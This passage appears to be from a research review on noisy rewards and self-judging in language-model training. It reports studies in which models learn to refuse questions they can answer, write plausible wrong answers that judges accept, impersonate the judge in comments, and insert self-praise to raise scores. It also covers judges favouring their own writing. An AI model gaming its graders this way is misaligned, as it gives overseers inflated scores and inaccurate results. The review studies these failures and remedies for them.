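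The errors may also add up over many steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the answer-key updates. This weak shared direction is enough to make the errors accumulate slightly faster than random steps would. The run lasted only 26 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse after hundreds. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested longer runs and found that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics. One general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions and then collapsed after 500 steps.

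Votes that point in the right direction at the start may therefore not keep doing so over a long run. As a model comes to give the same answer to every problem, its errors stop being specific to single problems, which was the condition that made them cancel.

### Twelve answers about former capitals

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how errors affect the finished model. Across 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run trained the model on 750 questions for 120 steps and then tested it on new ones.

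Many of the graders were other language models of roughly the same size, which judged each answer without seeing the correct one. At their default settings they accepted many wrong answers, and the models they trained seldom learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made these graders stricter. In one setting, each grader accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, Qwen3.5-9B accepted an answer from Llama only if it gave the answer a more than 98 percent chance of being right.

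Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states on a test list, including Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge, it answered "I don't know" to 98 percent of those questions, but to only about 1 percent of the questions about the capitals of 65 present-day states. None of these questions had appeared in training, but the training set contained twelve questions about other former states that Llama had answered correctly, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers.

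To test whether the twelve answers were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed set of verdicts copied from another strict judge. They then changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers and trained two models for each version.

| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Former capitals Llama refuses | Former capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
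| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect was even clearer with a more lenient set of verdicts, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama then refused to answer 5 percent of the questions about former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90 percent when all twelve were rejected. Those twelve questions were 1.6 percent of the training set. The model's overall score against the answer key differed by less than three points between the two cases, so someone watching only that score could easily have missed that the model was refusing most questions in one category.

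The models could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama models trained by the strict judges gave the right answer for 95 percent of the former capitals they had refused to name.

When a grader's errors had no pattern, what the model learned from them did not carry over to new questions. One grader used a hash, a calculation that turns a question and answer into an effectively arbitrary number, to accept and reward 35 percent of all possible wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of the model's wrong answers on the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones were rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36 percent, the rate expected by chance.

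A vote among five judges didn't protect the category. The panel was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet when Yue and Vance made it as strict as the single judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models refused 85 percent (Qwen) and 95 percent (Llama) of the former capitals. Voting removes mistakes that judges make independently, but these judges often rejected the same right answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. A looser panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but Yue and Vance didn't train a model with one.

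### Rewards from the untrained model's own vote

The same study tried a grader that used neither a judge nor correct answers. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, their shared answer became the label. If fewer did, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The labels then stayed fixed, so the model couldn't make them easier to match by giving more uniform answers.

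The scores below are for new questions. A model scores 100 if it answers every question correctly and 50 if it always answers "I don't know".

| Model and question set | Untrained | Trained on its own vote | Trained on the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 65.3 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 63.3 | 65.9 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 50.7 | 57.7 | 55.1 |
| Llama, PopQA | 80.7 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
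| Llama, TriviaQA | 78.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 61.1 | 60.9 | 59.8 |

On average, the own-vote models scored 0.2 points below those trained on the answer key. They refused 9 percent (Qwen) and 11 percent (Llama) of the former capitals, far fewer than the models trained by strict judges.

The near tie is partly due to a poor answer key. On NQ-open, the key accepts only answers that match a short reference text, and it rejected 37 to 39 percent of correct answers. Four of the six Qwen runs trained on it came to answer "I don't know" to every question, and the table omits those runs. On the other two question sets, the own vote scored about 1.2 points below the key. Models trained with a much stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 2 points above the own vote and refused none of the former capitals.

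The method also needs some labels. Qwen was overconfident on TriviaQA, where answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47 percent of the time, and rewarding those answers taught it to guess. Raising the threshold from 20 to 27 agreeing samples brought the score back to the level reached with the answer key, but you need some questions with known answers to discover that the threshold is too low.

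Training on the vote let the models answer with less compute but taught them few new facts. The trained model needed only one answer per question, but the untrained model scored 1.4 points higher when it sampled 32 answers to each new question and abstained as often as the trained model, on the questions where its samples agreed least. Grading against the correct answers corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than the model's own vote did.

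### Where the two studies differ

Wilson and colleagues found a drawback of frozen labels that is hard to see in Yue and Vance's scores. At step 20, they relabelled their model's samples with the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were right on 33 percent of problems, compared with 35 percent for the current labels, but they produced only 63 percent of the answer-key update, while the current labels produced 98 percent.

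One likely reason is that Yue and Vance penalised their models for moving away from the untrained version. About 95 percent of a trained model's right answers on new questions matched the answers it gave before training, so the old vote still described the current model well. Wilson and colleagues used no such penalty. The 63 percent is also mostly shrinkage, which slows learning without changing its direction. This fits with the stable training that Shafayat and colleagues saw with frozen labels.

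The two studies also found different amounts of transfer between questions. Training on mathematics problems corrected wrong majority answers on unseen problems, but training on factual questions carried over hardly any knowledge. This is probably because mathematics problems share methods, whereas knowing the capital of Yugoslavia doesn't help a model name the author of a novel. Factual questions do fall into kinds, however, and this was enough for a model to learn which kinds to refuse.

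### How far the claim about shared errors holds

Both studies changed the pattern of errors while keeping their number the same or nearly the same, and the outcome changed greatly. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found something similar when they trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely affected the final result. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", one model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct grader. In another test, a grader that wrongly accepted answers on one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while a grader that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more errors.

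However, a shared error isn't always harmful. The damage depends on what the model can do to avoid it. Egashira and colleagues also rejected right answers that contained a particular formatting symbol, and the model learned to avoid the symbol and then improved almost as usual. Yue and Vance's models had no similar workaround, because they couldn't change which country a question was about. They could only keep answering and lose the reward, or say "I don't know".

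The error rate still matters too, especially when all the errors go one way. Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer but rejects a share f of right answers at random. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p(1 − f) on average, so it beats the 0.5 for "I don't know" only if

p > 0.5 / (1 − f).

If f is 0.38, as on NQ-open, the model has to be at least 81 percent sure before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. If f is 0.5 or more, answering never does. Flipping verdicts on right and wrong answers equally often would leave the threshold at 50 percent, as long as fewer than half were flipped. Random rejections have no pattern across questions, but they all push the model towards abstaining. Llama trained on the NQ-open answer key abstained on 70 percent of new questions and scored lower than it had before training.

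*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which tested training on wrong answers generated by models, is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Wilson and colleagues' result. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random errors failed even when it used the true error rates. So these labels did more than shrink the update, although they came from the same kind of source as a majority vote. When a model sees the same wrong labels repeatedly, they may build up a shared effect that a measurement at one step would miss.

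The range of models and tasks is also narrow. Wilson and colleagues ran full training on only one model, with 4 billion parameters. Yue and Vance's main models had 7 to 8 billion, and the spread of refusals was weaker in the smaller models they tried. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on any category, so there was no shared error to test.

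## A model rewarded by its own verdicts

A majority vote works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, so it can't grade an essay or an explanation. A language model can read a single answer and give an opinion on it. This allows a training loop in which one model does everything:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The same model, working from a grading prompt, reads each answer and scores it without seeing a correct one.
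3. An update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.
4. The updated model writes and grades the next batch.

Freezing the judge stops it from changing with the writer. But any judge, frozen or not, reads each answer before scoring it, so a convincing answer can win approval even if it is wrong.

### The first versions, in 2024

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B to follow instructions and grade responses, using a few thousand examples based on human data. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each out of five. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the higher-scoring one more probable relative to the other. As judged by GPT-4, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo 9.9 percent of the time before this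 training, 15.4 percent after one round and 20.4 percent after two. It didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained the grading only indirectly. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a smaller Llama model also compared pairs of its own judgments, and training made the preferred judgment more likely. After two rounds, the mean score it gave had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The responses in this test all came from the untrained model, so the scores rose because the judge had become more generous. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second.

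The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo still rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. Training uses only the order of the scores within a prompt, so raising them all equally has no effect on training. But when scores bunch up at the maximum, the judge can no longer separate good responses from better ones, which the researchers name as a limitation.

A judge's standard can shift without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays over five rounds, using feedback and scores from a second copy of GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, whose scores fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human graders'. The gap between the original judge and the human graders was clear when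 writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

These results are old, and newer models have far surpassed the ones studied. The two training studies also measured success mainly by GPT-4's verdicts, so we can't tell from them whether the models became more correct or only more appealing to language models.

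### Higher pass rates, same accuracy

Researchers can tell the two apart using math problems with known answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran the loop on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In each round, the model wrote and judged four answers to each of 128 questions, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou then checked its answers to 1,319 test questions against an answer key that neither the writer nor the judge saw.

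With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct fell from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

Zhou also had the original, untrained judge grade the trained model's wrong answers. On a subset of 128 questions, the judge accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 percent of those from after. The judge was the same both times, so the difference came from the answers. The newly accepted answers were tidy but had arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge had accepted earlier, so padding doesn't explain why it accepted them.

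In a control run, Zhou kept the data and algorithm the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. This links the inflation to the judge's reward and rules out DPO itself as the cause.

### How large the gap can get

Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate) and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The pass rate p adds up the accepted answers of both kinds:

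p = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t).

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts everything (f = t = 1).

In the run with the least inflation, f rose from 0.651 to 0.906, while t stayed at about 0.96 and a at about 0.2. The pass rate therefore rose from 0.72 to 0.92, almost entirely because more wrong answers passed.

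| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4B, mathematics, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

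The first two rows come from an artificial setting. Zhou turned off the models' reasoning and asked for a short structured answer, to keep accuracy low on an easy task. When the models could reason step by step, the gap after training was only 0.086 to 0.125. The models were also small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The headline result therefore shows how badly the loop can fail, but it is a poor estimate of the usual effect.

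The third row is less reassuring than its small gap suggests, because the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap was small because there were few of them. A harder task could widen the gap again, and Zhou has some evidence of this from programming, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs per problem and then judged them. Choosing by its verdicts instead of taking a single program widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59 without any training, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

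The outcome also varies from run to run. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the five.

### Why other judges and panels failed

If the model had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a different judge would catch the errors. So Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to judges from other model families and to larger Qwen models, none of which was used in the training.

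| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, so a model's preference for its own writing can't fully explain the increase. The unanimous panel was barely stricter than Llama alone.

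Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their verdicts were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time. Because they respond to the same quality, all three accept it 36.5 percent of the time. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, that rises to 73 percent. Zhou proves that every voting rule has this problem if an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection.

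The proof assumes that one shared quality drives all the verdicts, which is only partly true of real judges. If the judges had made mistakes independently, at the false-positive rates in the table, they would have unanimously accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers after training. The real panel accepted 55 percent. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from the rise in each judge's false-positive rate, and a little came from overlap between their mistakes. Mistakes overlapped more in Yue and Vance's panel, whose members often rejected the same right answers.

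Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge that had played no part in the reward also rose, from 56 to 85 percent.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain hardly helped. The judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before comparing the two, and counted an acceptance only if the answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, although the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

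A simple bound explains why this can work. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer without any influence from the one on display, and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy).

Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of these problems when it worked alone, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7 percent if it checks answers independently. The rate was 71.9 percent, which means it wasn't doing so. Zhou calls this anchoring, because the displayed answer pulls the judge's answer towards it. In the formula from the first worked example, the judge's own answer is the reference b, and displaying the model's answer pushes k towards 1.

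Anchoring may not be the only cause. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation, so it may often have scored an answer before reasoning about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) measured the effect of order alone in a judge of code quality. Asking for the explanation before the score raised exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, while four rounds of rewriting the grading rules brought no lasting improvement. Some of Zhou's much larger improvement could also come from making the judge reason before it scores.

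Zhou also tried hiding the model's answer from the judge completely. The judge then accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of right ones, both before and after the self-judging training. When this blind check was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

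The remedy needs a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The remedy also needs answers that a program can check for a match, so it can't be used for the essays and explanations that made verdicts attractive.

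A committed answer is also a label generated by a model, and Zhou acknowledges that it offers less protection when the judge's errors are strongly correlated with the writer's. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems, while the writer, with its reasoning suppressed, could solve only 20 percent. A model training near the limit of its ability wouldn't be such a capable judge of its own answers.

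### The case for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it, so no judge reads the response. Each round trains the model on n samples and limits how far it can move from its previous version.

Their theorem concerns the share of prompts on which, after T rounds, the model still gives its own most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

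1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The starting model enters only through κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely response. A model that spreads its probability thinly has a large κ₀ and can easily fail after one round. But the second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.1, each extra round divides it by about 5.7, so a large κ₀ soon stops mattering.

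The theorem relies on three assumptions. The family of models must contain the exact solution to each round's training problem. The most likely response must have a probability of at least c for every prompt in every round, and its log probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least γ. The second assumption is hard to meet for long responses. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.99, a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004, which makes 1/√c about 150.

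Fu and colleagues call a response "optimal" if the model itself gives it the highest probability. A model that answers 1 to every question with complete certainty therefore satisfies their guarantee. Like He and colleagues' theorem about majority votes, the guarantee shows only that the model becomes more decisive, which doesn't make its answers correct. It also doesn't cover a model that grades responses by reading them.

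An experiment by Rentschler and Roberts (2026) provides a stronger argument for self-judging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, they also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K. After each solution, they asked the current model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, and across six trials it stayed close to that of a model trained on the answer key.

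This seems to contradict Zhou, but their model could write out its working, which gave it an honest way to earn more approval. It was also a base model with no instruction training, and some of the rise probably came from learning to finish and state an answer, as with majority voting.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model's solutions became formulaic, repeating the answer or asserting that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

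They also compared the live judge with a frozen copy and found little difference in accuracy over the shorter runs. With two other frozen judges, from different model families, accuracy rose and then declined. Together with Zhou's test of the untrained judge, this suggests that drift in the judge's parameters isn't the main problem in these experiments, since a model can learn to exploit a judge that never changes.

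### Adding a critic

In debate training, a second player, the critic, tries to persuade the judge not to accept a wrong answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver and the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen during training.

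The solver writes a solution, the critic argues that it is wrong, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is the remaining share, so if the solver wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. None of the three sees the correct answer.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward rose while its accuracy and the reliability of the judge's verdicts declined. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

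| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. Debate's steadiness probably matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training. But Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the steadiness may come from slower training.

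The critic also needed a length limit. With no limit, it learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training would by default produce critics that exploit the judge. They also mention another group's similar experiment, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

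They then made the judge much weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of this, bringing accuracy close to that of the ordinary judge with a critic and no reply. Critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave results about as bad as having no critic, or worse. All these experiments used a frozen judge, so they don't show whether debate would keep a judge's verdicts accurate if training were also changing the judge.

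### Checks that can't be persuaded

Another remedy bases some of the judge's verdicts on something the model's writing can't influence. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into a small share of the judge's prompts. When 10 percent of the prompts included it, accuracy stayed stable through the long runs that had previously collapsed, and at 1 percent it declined only slightly. A few correct answers may therefore be enough to stabilise training on a much larger set of problems, at least in grade-school mathematics.

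Alibaba's Qwen Team used program checks in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts what a computer system will return after an action, such as the output of a terminal command. A language-model judge scored the predictions on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

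In response, the team combined the judge's scores with a pass-or-fail program check, in a ratio of nine to one, on the data that had one. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so that praise there earned no reward. They also showed the judge only the extracted prediction, without the model's reasoning. They report that training with the combined reward was stable, but because they used all three measures together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the program check.

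Wahi went further and let program checks overrule the judge. Wahi's systems rewrite the prompts of legal and code-review assistants and keep the versions that score best. In one case, the rewriting filled the assistant's explanations with words the judge rewarded. The score for reasoning rose from 23 to 80 percent, but the assistant was no better at finding defects. Wahi then required each change to pass fixed rules on its size, format and content before a judge scored it, and the system reversed any change that lowered the measured pass rate. In about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that would have cut a pass rate from 89 to 33 percent.

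Fixed rules can catch only what a program can recognise. One of Wahi's judges failed an assistant that reported an illegal three-year contract term as the main problem in a clause, because the clause also contained a stray semicolon. Wahi lists this kind of misjudgment as unsolved.

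## How far language-model judges favour their own writing

The judges in the last section graded models that were being trained to get higher grades from them. Researchers also use judges outside training, for example when they have one model rank itself and several others. A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A high rating alone doesn't show self-preference, because the judge may have written the better answer.

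Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8.0 out of 10 and a rival's answer 7.0. The raw gap is 1.0. A trusted rating puts the judge's answer at 7.6, so the judge has given itself an excess of only 0.4. Even that may not be self-preference. If the trusted rating of the rival's answer is 6.6, the judge overrated both answers by 0.4 and is merely lenient. If it is 7.2, the judge overrated itself by 0.4 and underrated its rival by 0.2, which makes 0.6 in its own favour. In general,

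self-preference = (judge's score for itself − trusted score for itself) − (judge's score for the rival − trusted score for the rival).

Finding a rating to trust is the hard part. Researchers have used human votes, answer keys and panels of other models, and their conclusions depend heavily on which they chose.

### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles. Each model then received pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it picked which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own work 73.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

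The models also favoured their own summaries. The experimenters had no human ratings for these pairs, but they could compare how two models judged the same pair when each had written one of the summaries. If the models agreed about quality, their preferences for their own work would add up to 1, but the total was more than 1.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 examples raised accuracy above 90 percent. Across the trained models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. In a more direct test, they swapped the model names attached to the summaries. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name, but on the other the swap made no clear difference.

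*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared eight language-model judges with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5 percent of the time. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight judges. Three weaker models had negative differences, meaning they underrated their own answers.

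The researchers attributed this bias to familiarity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, these judges treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same, which suggests that authorship had no separate effect. However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias.

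The 52 points may also overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of these pairs, so the few it lost were probably close calls. A judge that favours GPT-4 when unsure, because GPT-4 usually wins, would make most of its mistakes on the pairs GPT-4 lost.

### Deserved preference and guesswork

Tasks with checkable answers provide a firmer reference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven rivals in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Better problem-solvers chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, its choice was right 97 percent of the time.

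But when that model's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it chose its own 86 percent of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model rarely failed a problem that a rival solved. It would therefore give few wrong verdicts when used to compare models, but would rarely catch its own mistakes.

For open-ended tasks, a panel's verdict can replace an answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models as its trusted rating. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3 percent of the wins against a Llama model of similar size. The panel gave it 54.5 percent, so Qwen had underrated itself, even though its own figure alone would look like slight favouritism. On a sample of 100 pairs, the panel agreed with human annotators 74 percent of the time, which is enough to detect large biases but not to settle differences of two percentage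 points.

In the same study, small judges looked far more biased than large ones, but a small judge could look very biased just by choosing at random. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave itself 41.7 points more than the panel did, while one with 14 billion parameters gave itself only 2.1 more. The rival was a 70-billion-parameter model that nearly always wrote the better answer, so a small judge choosing at random would give itself half the wins when it deserved very few.

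In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's preference for its own writing from guessing on hard questions. They took cases in which the judge had written the worse of two answers and recorded how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model, also worse than the rival answer, and recorded the vote again. Because the question is the same, its difficulty can't explain any extra votes for the judge's own answer.

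Their results for the Qwen2.5 family on general requests show how much this changes:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Larger judges look fairer in the middle column, but in the right-hand column only the larger judges show self-preference. The small judges were guessing. Larger judges make fewer errors overall, but more of those errors favour their own writing.

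Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. On average, they attributed 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The rest of the self-preference may come from the judge's factual errors rather than favouritism towards an author. A judge that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and later choose that answer, whoever wrote it, over a different wrong answer from another model.

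### Judges ranking current models

Self-preference is easier to see when several capable models rank the same answers. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with their authorship hidden. The study compares the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. The first two columns below are derived from the study's figures.

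| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

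On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of rival answers, but the other judges usually ranked it first or second too, so most of that preference was deserved. The other judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, so their quality does not explain why it favoured them.

The evidence is weaker for the two Qwen models. A judge that ranks carelessly pushes every answer towards the middle of the list, which raises answers that belong near the bottom. That alone could explain a difference of 0.32.

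Scores and ranks can give opposite results about whether a judge favours its own writing. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94 percent of the competition because it was even stricter with everyone else's. A study that looked only at scores would have concluded that it underrated its own answers.

The preference persisted through several changes to the procedure. It was 1.26 places when the judges had no scoring criteria and between 0.53 and 0.62 in simulated consultations with patients. But the trusted rating here comes from seven other models, and doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol detected medical errors that the others missed, this measure would count its better judgment as bias.

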